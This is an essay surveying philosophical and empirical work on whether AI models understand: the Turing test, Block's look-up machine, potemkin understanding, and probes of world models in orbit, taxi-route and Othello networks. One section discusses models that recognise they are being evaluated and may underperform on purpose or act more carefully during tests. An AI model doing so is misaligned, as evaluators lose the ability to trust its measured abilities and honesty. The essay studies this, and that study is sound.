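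A system that predicts well across a wide range of cases may rely on many separate rules rather than one. Freeborn argues that this is typical of neural networks. In a common design, the network learns a function made of many flat pieces joined at their edges, each fitted to nearby data. Freeborn's "fractured understanding hypothesis" is that such networks often understand their targets in his limited sense, but in fragments that are reliable locally and share few general principles. A network trained on planetary orbits, as in one recent experiment, might forecast them as well as Newton's law does and still have learned no law that applies to a falling apple. Whether the instrumentalist would say that it understands gravity depends on whether it is tested on falling objects as well as orbits.

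## What behaviour can show about understanding

A researcher could test whether a network that forecasts orbits understands gravity by asking it about falling apples. Teachers test students in a similar way, since nobody can directly observe what another person understands. Philosophers disagree about whether good answers are ever enough to show understanding, and the best-known argument for relying on them is about machines.

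### Judging by conversation

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with one that an experiment could answer. He described a game in which an interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

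The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. Instead of arguing about this endlessly, he wrote, people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

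Turing then imagined an oral examination on a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate says that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the candidate says that nobody would welcome the comparison. When the examiner mentions that Christmas is a winter's day, the candidate answers that the phrase suggests a typical winter's day, not a special one. Turing said that examiners use such interviews to discover whether someone understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In most of the questions, the examiner changes a word and asks what would follow, which tests the ability that Woodward ties to understanding.

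Turing's reply shows that anyone who demands certainty that a machine understands should demand the same certainty about other people. But it doesn't show that the same answers are equally good evidence of understanding from a machine as from a person. Other people have brains like ours and learned to speak much as we did, so if we could give some answers only by understanding the subject, we have reason to think that another person who gives them understands it too. We have less reason to assume this about a machine.

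In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro warns against letting such background beliefs overrule all other evidence. Because printers didn't believe that Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman, had written her poems, eighteen prominent Bostonians examined her in 1772 and signed a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet, and Gilestro argues nothing she wrote could have changed his mind. Gilestro compares only the form of the argument with disputes about AI, and says the wrongs done to enslaved people have no parallel there.

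Language models have passed several versions of the Turing test. Gilestro cites a 2024 experiment in which judges mistook GPT-4 for a person 54 per cent of the time, and a 2025 study in which GPT-4.5, given suitable instructions, passed the original three-participant version. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, objects that there is no single Turing test. He borrows Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation with an ordinary person and aggressive probing by an expert.

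A friendly conversation is an easy test for a program to pass. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. A version of it takes only 200 lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

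### A machine with every answer ready

Weizenbaum's program would soon fail under expert questioning. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block explains how his look-up machine could survive it. Programmers list every string of sentences that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's contributions all make sense, perhaps as things Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence from that string. After each further reply from the judge, it looks for strings that begin with the whole conversation so far and does the same.

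The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, playing white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. His play is brilliant, but it isn't evidence that he is good at chess.

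Even 100-word strings are too numerous to store, and an hour's conversation is much longer. If it has 10,000 characters, or roughly 1,700 words, and the keyboard has 30 symbols, the number of possible strings is

30¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10^(10,000 × 1.4771) ≈ 10¹⁴⁷⁷¹.

Most of the strings are gibberish, but even if only one in 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ made sense, 10⁷⁷¹ would remain, far more than the 10⁸⁰ or so atoms in the observable universe. Block discusses a smaller estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, each 100 sentences long, with 10¹⁵ meaningful choices for each sentence. He also suggests storing only one reply to each thing the judge might say. Since the judge types half the sentences, this roughly halves the exponent, still leaving about 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations.

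Block answers that his machine needs only to be logically possible. He is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and one conceivable counterexample refutes a definition. But Turing's proposal doesn't have to be a definition. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, quotes the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who say that Turing claimed only that a machine that does well in the game does in fact think. A machine that couldn't exist in practice is not a counterexample to that claim. So Block seems right that behaviour doesn't logically guarantee understanding, but a judge who faces a machine of ordinary size can rule out that it uses his table.

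McDermott doubts that the table lacks intelligence. Programmers wouldn't have to invent the replies, because a computer could automatically convert a working model of a mind into a table, as software engineers sometimes speed up a program by calculating its results in advance. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should credit the table with them too. This isn't fully convincing, because the table works nothing out during the conversation, and whatever connected its answers was in the program that produced them. Its good answers would be evidence of understanding, but the understanding might belong to the original program.

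*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. McDermott mentions that its behaviour might give it away if judges compared notes after their separate conversations and discovered that the same table had produced the replies in all of them.

Block also imagines a computer that starts from the position, velocity and charge of every particle in a person's body and calculates what the person would type. This machine is much like the café simulation, and it needs no extra storage for a longer conversation. Block thinks it would behave like someone doing philosophy without doing any, because it only computes the paths of particles. He offers this as an opinion, and it is less secure than his verdict on the table, because the simulated person would have the abilities and internal connections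 that understanding may depend on.

Today's language models are neither tables nor particle simulators. Gilestro notes that Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes and its training text 4 to 15 terabytes, so the model is 30 to 100 times too small to store all of it. Millière and Buckner add that language models memorise some passages word for word but also write text that appears nowhere in their training data. However, a model may still have stored the question on the test, and it may have learned rules of thumb that work only on familiar kinds of questions.

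### How much a pass is worth

A shortcut is a way of producing right answers without the ability that the examiner wants to measure. Bayes' rule, which tells us how to revise a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a pass counts against the possibility of a shortcut:

odds after the pass = odds before × P(pass if it understands) / P(pass if it uses a shortcut).

Passing a test multiplies the odds that a system understands a subject by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a system that understands would pass divided by the probability that one using a shortcut would pass. Suppose an examiner starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that a system understands the subject and an 80 per cent chance that it uses a shortcut, which makes the odds 1 to 4. If a system that understands would pass 95 per cent of the time and one using a shortcut would pass 90 per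 cent of the time, the ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and a pass raises the probability of understanding from 20 to 21 per cent. If the shortcut would pass only 5 per cent of the time, the ratio is 19, and a pass raises the probability from 20 to 83 per cent.

Repeating a weak test doesn't reliably make up for its weakness, because the results usually aren't independent. If they were, 55 passes on the first kind of test would count for slightly more than one pass on the second. But a system that gets one question right by relying on a telltale phrase will get the other questions with that phrase right too. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions for comparing systems, can therefore contain thousands of items and still provide little evidence of understanding.

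A system that understands fails the first test 5 per cent of the time and a shortcut fails it 10 per cent of the time, so a failure halves the odds that the system understands. A single failure on this test is therefore better evidence than a single pass, provided that nothing else caused the failure.

A question that is new to a model can still allow a shortcut. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, the researcher Keyon Vafa gives the example of asking a language model in what order to stack things to balance a marble on an inflatable beach ball on a stove pot on grass. Models answer correctly although they presumably haven't seen the question, and Vafa says this suggests that they have an effective model of the physical world. But the question already names the objects from top to bottom, so a system that knew nothing about marbles could answer by reversing the list.

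### Whether "real understanding" is an idle idea

Gilestro puts Turing's game into a similar form. Let I be the claim that a system is intelligent, B the evidence from its behaviour, and M the evidence about its mechanism, including how engineers trained it and what researchers find inside it. Then

P(I | B, M) ∝ P(B, M | I) × P(I).

Turing deliberately left mechanism out of his test. Gilestro thinks this was sensible in 1950, but that critics of AI now ignore mechanism when the behaviour is impressive and bring it up when they want to deny intelligence. Gilestro wants everyone to count evidence from both behaviour and mechanism openly. To show how much a machine's history influences people's judgement, Gilestro imagines recovering a present-day language model from an alien probe, with no knowledge of its training. Gilestro suspects that many readers would then consider the model more likely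 to be intelligent.

The formula is correct, but it doesn't give the probability of seeing the same evidence if the system were not intelligent. Much of the disagreement is about that probability. Someone unimpressed by a model passing a law exam may agree that a good lawyer would pass, but think that a system that had memorised enough old exams would pass too.

Gilestro's main target is a critic who accepts all the evidence about behaviour and mechanism but still says that "real" understanding is missing. If the missing property has no observable effect, the likelihood ratio is 1 for every possible test, so no result can change the critic's opinion. Gilestro asks critics to name in advance a test that someone could run and that would also count as evidence of understanding in a person or an animal, and to change their minds if a system passes.

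This demand is fair, but it affects fewer critics than it may seem to. It doesn't affect Block, whose table differs from a mind in its mechanism, or anyone who suspects a shortcut, since shortcuts fail on some questions. It does affect a critic who grants a system every relevant ability and internal connection but still won't say that it understands. Harnad could reply that the system lacks the feeling of understanding, but Gilestro leaves consciousness aside. The argument shows that there is no support for believing in a difference nobody can detect, but such a difference might still exist.

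When someone has to decide whether to rely on a system's answer, Rapaport seems wrong to think that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take the system to be intelligent. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling patient. The model may have scored 95 per cent on a medical benchmark, but it could have done so largely through shortcuts. Its record on similar patients would help more, but the doctor can't tell which patients are similar without knowing the disease, which is what she is asking about. So she needs to know whether the model understands, in the sense of grasping how causes, symptoms and treatments fit together. A model that does should do better on unusual cases.

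### Models that define a concept and then misuse it

School exams also leave out most of the questions a teacher could ask. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain that exams still work on people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few well-chosen questions will reveal it.

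Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels every relevant example as valid or invalid. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that any *human* interpretation that agrees with the correct one on those questions agrees with it everywhere. If a language model can misunderstand the concept in ways that people don't, it may answer all the keystone questions correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

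In their main experiment they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

- When they had to say whether an example fitted the concept, they were wrong about 28 per cent of the time, where guessing would be wrong half the time. (The paper doubles this figure, so that 1 stands for guessing.)
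- When they had to write an example that met certain conditions, they failed 40 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 23 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62 per cent for Qwen2-VL.
- When they had to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit, they also failed 40 per cent of the time.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked about the poem, GPT-4o identified the mistake.

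The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that the researchers didn't give the same tasks to people, and that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they say no human who understood the concept would make, but these are no substitute for measuring how people do on the same tasks. Even so, definitions are still a poor test, because textbooks and websites are full of them and a model could easily repeat one without being able to use it. A correct definition therefore has a likelihood ratio like that of the first of the two tests above. Also requiring a model to classify some examples correctly only modestly improved predictions of whether it would classify further examples correctly.

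Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models' answers are consistent. They asked a model for an example of a concept, then asked it separately whether that example was a good one. GPT-4o's answers conflicted in 32 per cent of cases, compared with only 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. But R1 was no better than the related DeepSeek-V3 at writing examples and worse at editing them, so a model can evidently be consistent about a concept it often misapplies.

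All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages don't measure how often current models make such mistakes. The point about exams doesn't depend on the percentages, and Queloz and Beckmann offer a possible explanation for it. They argue that a language model produces its answers through many mechanisms that run in parallel, some more reliable than others. People who can explain something can usually apply it too, but in a model the two abilities may come from different mechanisms, in which case an examiner would have to test each one separately. On their account, a failure also doesn't show that the model has no sound way of doing the task, since other mechanisms may have overridden it.

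### Altered problems and newer models

Changing a problem can prevent a model from repeating a familiar solution. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) did this by changing the laws of physics. In one of its three invented worlds, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. If a steady force of 6 units acts on a mass of 2 units in that world, the mass moves at a constant speed of 3 and stops when the force stops, whereas in our world it would keep speeding up. A model that only repeats school physics would give the wrong answer.

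After three stages of questions, the models had to report whether they had made any mistakes. Among trials with a mistake, they reported none in 5 of 6 in the first world, 7 of 9 in the second and 10 of 15 in the third. The numbers are small, and they don't measure how often the models made mistakes, because they leave out the trials without any. They do suggest that models, like the people who thought they understood Baer and colleagues' simulated AI, are poor judges of their own understanding.

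Another approach is to test the abilities that a right answer seems to require. *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) compared models' answers about physical scenes with their results on five smaller tests of perception and physical knowledge. If the models relied on that knowledge, they should have done much better when they passed all five, but the difference was small, and sometimes they did worse. The study concludes that the models often used shortcuts. Another possible explanation is that the smaller tests measured things the main questions didn't need. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now well out of date.

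Newer models do better on some tasks that were hard for older ones. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) tested models that reason before answering on short stories about what people think and intend. These models made no mistakes on the stories about lies, pretend play, jokes, white lies and misunderstandings, and Claude, with its reasoning switched on, answered every question correctly. In a story about a double bluff, some models considered that a person might avoid the obvious hiding place, a shed, and choose a tree, but they still settled on the shed because it hides things better. Their wrong answer came from sensible reasoning, so it is only weak evidence that they don't understand bluffing.

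A model may find the right answer and still not give it. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on spatial versions of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. Some of the models that reasoned longest formed a wrong belief early on. Their reasoning included doubts about this belief at least once in 89.4 per cent of attempts, but they gave it up in only 7.5 per cent. In 36 attempts, a model reached the correct solution through reasoning supported by an observation or a calculation, then rejected it. One model correctly computed where a falling block would land, but submitted its first guess because it was unsure how far the block would fall. An examiner who saw only the final answer would conclude that the model couldn't do the calculation.

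A model may score low on a test for reasons unrelated to its ability. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, describes tests of Claude Fable 5, which refuses some scientific questions for safety reasons. The model scored 93.18 per cent on a benchmark of graduate-level science when another Claude model answered the questions it refused. Its score fell to 55.56 per cent, and its rank from second to 94th, when the testers counted its refusals as failures.

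### Questions that nobody had answered

A model can't look up the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. Gilestro reports that Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a research agent, built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on 700 open conjectures from a database of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It found apparently new solutions to five of them, which mathematicians confirmed were correct. The researchers also searched the agent's reasoning for signs that it had copied from earlier work.

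More famous problems followed, including the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified its AI-found proof in November. In July, Terence Tao discussed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that was found with the AI model Fable. The conjecture says that if certain formulas built from polynomials can be undone near every point, then other polynomials can undo them everywhere. Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to check but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it.

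These results rule out stored answers, and Tao's remark makes blind search an unlikely explanation for at least one of them. They don't rule out every method that works without understanding. A program that can check each step of a proof could try many combinations of known techniques and keep those that work, as the engineer did with the oracle. But many human proofs also combine known techniques, so anyone who dismisses a model's proof for that reason should be prepared to dismiss those proofs too.

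An examiner could question the model about its proof, as Turing's examiner questioned the candidate about the sonnet. Someone who understands Zagier's proof can say what goes wrong when 21 replaces 13, and why. If a model could answer many such questions about a new proof of its own, its success would be hard to explain without crediting it with some understanding.

When a model is tested on an open problem, the examiner doesn't know the answer either and may find it hard to judge partial progress. Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test that avoids this. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that he wants to know whether a model that has learned only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Einstein completed the theory in 1915, so the model couldn't have read it, but today's physicists know it and could judge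 partial progress towards it.

The result would be informative mainly if the model succeeded, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed. Suppose that 1 per cent of systems that understood the physics of 1911 would find the theory, compared with one in 100,000 of those that relied on shortcuts. A success would then make the odds that the model understood the physics 1,000 times higher, while a failure would lower them by only about 1 per cent. The examiners would have to keep modern footnotes and wrongly dated books out of the training data, and avoid giving hints in their questions, such as by asking whether space might be curved.

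Some researchers use language models trained only on old texts to simulate people from the past. Such a model could take easier versions of the test, such as deriving a result that scientists published a few years after its newest training text. These discoveries need less genius, so failing to make them would be stronger evidence that the model lacks understanding.

### When a model recognises the test

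It is doubtful that current models behave in tests as they would elsewhere, though examiners usually assume that systems do. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the company's tests of the model, reported in November 2026 that the model showed more signs of having detected that it was being evaluated. According to research that Gilestro cites, a model may also represent this possibility internally without mentioning it.

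Turing expected machines to adapt to the examiner. He pointed out that a machine could give itself away in his game by being too good at arithmetic, and that one built to win would make mistakes on purpose. Block similarly says that an intelligent machine might not act intelligently if its programming led it to believe that this was against its interests. A model that recognises a test could also underperform on purpose, so a poor result may reflect its goals instead of its abilities. It could also behave more carefully than usual, which makes good results on tests of honesty or caution harder to trust. Faking an ability one lacks is much harder, and a correct proof is still correct if the model recognised the test.

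## Testing what a predictive model has learned

Researchers can prevent a model from recognising that it is being tested by studying small networks trained on only one kind of data. A network trained only on planetary positions has no information that would distinguish a test from other input. The researchers also know which law produced the data, so they can check whether the network learned that law or found another way to predict. Some give the network a new task that the law would help with, and others examine its internal workings.

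### From orbits to forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on ten million simulated solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws. It had 109 million weights and learned to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. On solar systems that were not in its training data, its R² was above 0.9999. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.)

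Kepler could predict orbits too. To find out whether the network had got as far as Newton, the researchers fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a small set of examples of a new task. The task was to give the force between a planet and its sun, which in Newton's theory is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network received the true forces at 1 per cent of the points on our own planets' orbits, and its predictions for the rest were poor. The researchers then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted its answers. For one sample of systems the program found F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't mention distance at all. Four other samples gave four other formulas, none of them like Newton's.

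As a check, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that bases each prediction on the two most similar known cases. The search program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions every time.

This comparison is not quite fair, because the simple method received the planet's mass and the network didn't. The force is proportional to that mass, but a light planet's orbit around a heavy sun hardly depends on it, so a list of positions doesn't reveal it. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies then move noticeably, so their positions reveal something about the masses, but the search still returned a wrong law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ. The lack of information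 about mass therefore doesn't seem to explain the failure.

The researchers ran a smaller version of the test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the others. The prompt called the forces only "outcomes", but a physicist might have guessed. In the example that the paper prints, the outcome is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01), with the sun at the origin. By the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance has fallen from about 728 to 657, so an inverse-square law gives

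2.91 × 10⁻⁵ × 728/657 ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

Most of the models' answers were poor. Newton's law presumably appeared many times in the training text of all three models, so they failed to apply a law they could have stated, much as other models defined concepts correctly and then misused them. The three models are now well out of date, and the test covered only five solar systems.

### A network that sees two positions

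*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found a simpler reason for the orbit network's failure. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. The network started training with no information about which bins were next to each other, such as 3,500 and 3,501. It never fully learned this, so it lacked the accurate distances needed to apply an inverse-square law. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates from the network's internal codes for the bins, they got an R² of only about 0.86.

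Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on exact coordinates, adding noise to the training positions so that the networks would learn to recover from small errors. The result depended on how many past positions a network could use. A network that could use 100 positions encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly in its internal states (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). A network that could use only two encoded the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). They call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

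A little arithmetic makes the second result less surprising. If Δt is a short time step and a is the planet's acceleration, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)².

The first two terms give the planet's position if it kept moving in a straight line at the same speed. To predict well from two positions, a network has to add something close to a(Δt)², and because acceleration is proportional to force, it can hardly avoid computing the force. The experiment shows that a network can learn the inverse-square relation when the researchers have prevented it from predicting in other ways, which they chose to do because they already knew the form of Newton's equations. All the orbits had the same sun, and the tests covered only orbits. Liu and colleagues expect a Newtonian network to perform better in situations unlike its training data, but they call this speculation.

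The Keplerian network made better long-range forecasts because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise. Choosing the network with the more accurate predictions would therefore have meant choosing the one that represented the force less well.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

An earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), shows why correct next steps can be such weak evidence of what a model has learned. It describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. Any column that isn't full is a legal choice, so a program that ignores the game and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

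Their main experiment used directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, mapped as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They trained one transformer, with 89.3 million weights, on the shortest routes between real pick-up and drop-off points, and another, with 1.5 billion weights, on random routes. Nearly all the turns both models predicted were legal, and the first model found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new journeys.

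Two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same onward directions. The shortest-route model met this condition for only 10 per cent of the cases tested, and the random-route model for 50 per cent. The researchers then drew the map that the random-route model's directions implied. It included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To see whether a few errors could have caused this, they added errors at the same rate to directions from the true map. The map they drew from those directions looked much more like Manhattan.

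Detours exposed the weakness in practice. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of the shortest-route model's turns with random legal ones, the share of its journeys that reached the destination by real streets fell from 99 to 69 per cent. The random-route model did far better, completing 74 per cent of its journeys even when they replaced three-quarters of its turns. Yet the strange map came from this model's directions, so a model can have an incoherent map and still recover well from detours. It probably learned to recover because random routes include many turns that lead away from the destination.

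The study also tested language models on puzzles about who sits in which seat. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, and so allowed the same further clues, GPT-4's answers about which further clues were possible matched only 21 per cent of the time.

### Predicting people's choices

The researchers in these experiments knew the law or the map in advance. Nobody has such a law for human decisions, so it is harder to say what a model that predicts them has learned. The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *Centaur* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model with 70 billion weights, on written records of 160 psychology experiments, which included more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. In almost every experiment, Centaur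 predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than psychologists' models did. It also still predicted choices well when the story around a task changed, for example from spaceships to magic carpets.

According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Centaur's makers consider it a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, and see its success in reproducing behaviour as a sign that it shares some of the mechanisms of human thought. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition. It specifies no mechanism, and the same method would probably fit any sufficiently regular data, even data that people didn't produce. If so, a model could make equally good predictions by using shortcuts, and Centaur's accuracy hardly favours one theory of the mind over another.

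Researchers at Zhejiang University altered the instructions given to Centaur, either removing the task description or replacing it with an order to give one fixed answer. Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions, though less accurately. A person who understood the new order would have followed it. Centaur apparently relied partly on patterns in the sequence of choices, which would explain how it could score well on the unaltered experiments without understanding the tasks.

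Centaur can still be useful to psychologists in the way that Deutsch's oracle would be to engineers. If Centaur correctly predicts choices that a theory gets wrong, the theory has missed some regularity, which researchers then have to identify.

### Reading a board from a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer with 25 million weights on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only each game's list of moves, such as "C4", without the board or the rules.

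The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. To rule out memorization as the explanation, the researchers trained a second network on games that never began with one particular move of the four possible opening moves. The second network's error rate on ordinary games was still 0.02 per cent.

They then looked for the board inside the network with a probe, a small program that tries to read a fact from a network's internal states. It works like this:

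1. Run the network on part of a game and record the 512 numbers, called activations, that one of its layers produces after the latest move.
2. Work out from the rules what is really on a particular square at that point: a black disc, a white disc or nothing.
3. Repeat this for many games, and train the probe to give the contents of the square from the 512 numbers.
4. Test the probe on games that were not in its training data.

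The best probes were wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time. Similar probes on a network with random weights were wrong about a quarter of the time, so most of the information came from training. But these probes were themselves small neural networks, and as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, such a probe might have computed the board on its own from a record of the moves. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, is too simple to do that, but Li's linear probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time.

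Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) solved this problem in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by testing whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. A linear probe on the same network was then correct up to 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for black and white. The network does represent the board, but it represents discs as "mine" or "yours" rather than by colour.

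Some of that accuracy is possible without tracking captures, because a disc stays on its square once played. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes' accuracy with the accuracy of assuming that discs never change colour. Only accuracy above that level shows that the network tracks captures. By this measure too, the case for a world model is strongest when discs are labelled "mine" and "yours".

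### Changing the board

A probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. Nanda and colleagues tested this by editing the activations. For each square, the linear probe supplies a list of 512 numbers, v, that points towards "mine". To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", they added a multiple of this list to the activations x at every layer:

x′ = x + αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. Nobody altered the list of moves. If the network chooses moves by consulting this internal board, its predictions should now be legal on the edited board.

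After the edit, the network's predictions closely matched the altered board. The researchers counted as errors every illegal move among the network's top predictions and every legal move missing from them. Judged against the altered board, the predictions had 2.72 errors per position without the edit and 0.10 with it. When the edit removed a disc instead, the errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. Li and colleagues had already obtained similar results with a more complicated editing method, even for boards that no legal game could reach, where the network can't have memorised the right moves.

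Editing the network serves the same purpose as removing a domino from Hofstadter's machine. The researchers also said beforehand which state they would change and what effect the change should have, so the test avoids the objection that defenders of world models can add a new state after every failure.

### Hundreds of small rules

We can know that the network represents the board without knowing how it works out what is on it. In 2024, a group that analyzed the same network found units that apply narrow rules. One unit activates when a player has just played A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This is often right, since a disc on A4 may well have captured the row, and later layers usually correct it when it is wrong. The rule doesn't cover the next row down, so the network needs another rule there.

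The group found the same thing when it looked at how the network picks moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal, and single units in three of the later layers detected about three-quarters of them almost perfectly. The group's best guess was that the network had learned a "bag of heuristics", though it couldn't rule out that the network also used a more general method. Nanda and colleagues had also noticed that, late in the game, the network often identifies legal moves before it has finished computing the state of the board, so it must have some way of finding moves that doesn't need the whole position.

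A person learns a single rule of capture, applies it to any line of discs, and updates the board one move at a time. The network can't update the board this way, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has only eight layers to process them. A network of this shape may be able to do no better than apply many rules at once. Those rules give the right answer on an ordinary board, but someone who had learned the general rule could also play on a 10-by-10 board. Freeborn's term "fractured understanding" seems to fit the network well.

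In 2025, Vafa and colleagues added a transfer test, in which they fine-tuned a network trained on Othello moves to write out the whole board. It often got discs wrong, but its board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one, which suggests that it kept mainly what it needed for predicting moves. Training on moves still helped with other tasks. After fine-tuning, a transformer already trained on Othello moves could say which colour had more discs 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one that started from scratch.

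The choice of games matters as much here as the choice of routes did for the taxis. Li's team also trained a network on about 112,000 championship games, and 5 per cent of its top predictions were illegal moves. In the taxi paper, Vafa and colleagues forced both Othello networks to continue from moves they hadn't chosen. The network trained on random games still played almost perfectly, but the one trained on championship games failed at once. Strong players avoid most positions, so their games show little about which moves are legal there. But there were also far more random games, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the kind of games from the effect of their number.

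Later work supports the main finding. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained transformers on several variants of Othello at once, and linear probes could still recover the board state in each variant. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) returned to Li's network and found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves stays low, reaching about 7 per cent near the end of the game. Linear probes could also distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and separate three kinds of illegal move, such as playing on an occupied square. Cao and colleagues haven't yet edited the internal states these probes read, so it isn't known whether the network uses them. All these results come from networks thousands of times smaller than the largest language models.

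### Three tiers of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz try to say what such findings imply about understanding. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding according to what the model connects.

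Conceptual understanding, the lowest tier, connects different appearances of the same thing. One example is a pattern of activations in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. The pattern is active when the model receives a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or text that mentions it, in any of several languages. Its strongest activations occur only for that bridge. When Anthropic's researchers held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model wrote that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the pattern influences the model's output, but forcing it so far beyond its usual range is a crude test of what it normally does.

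At the second tier, state-of-the-world understanding, a model connects concepts into facts, such as Michael Jordan being a basketball player, and tracks changes. The Othello network's board seems to belong here. A model reaches the third tier, principled understanding, when it replaces memorised facts with a compact principle that connects them.

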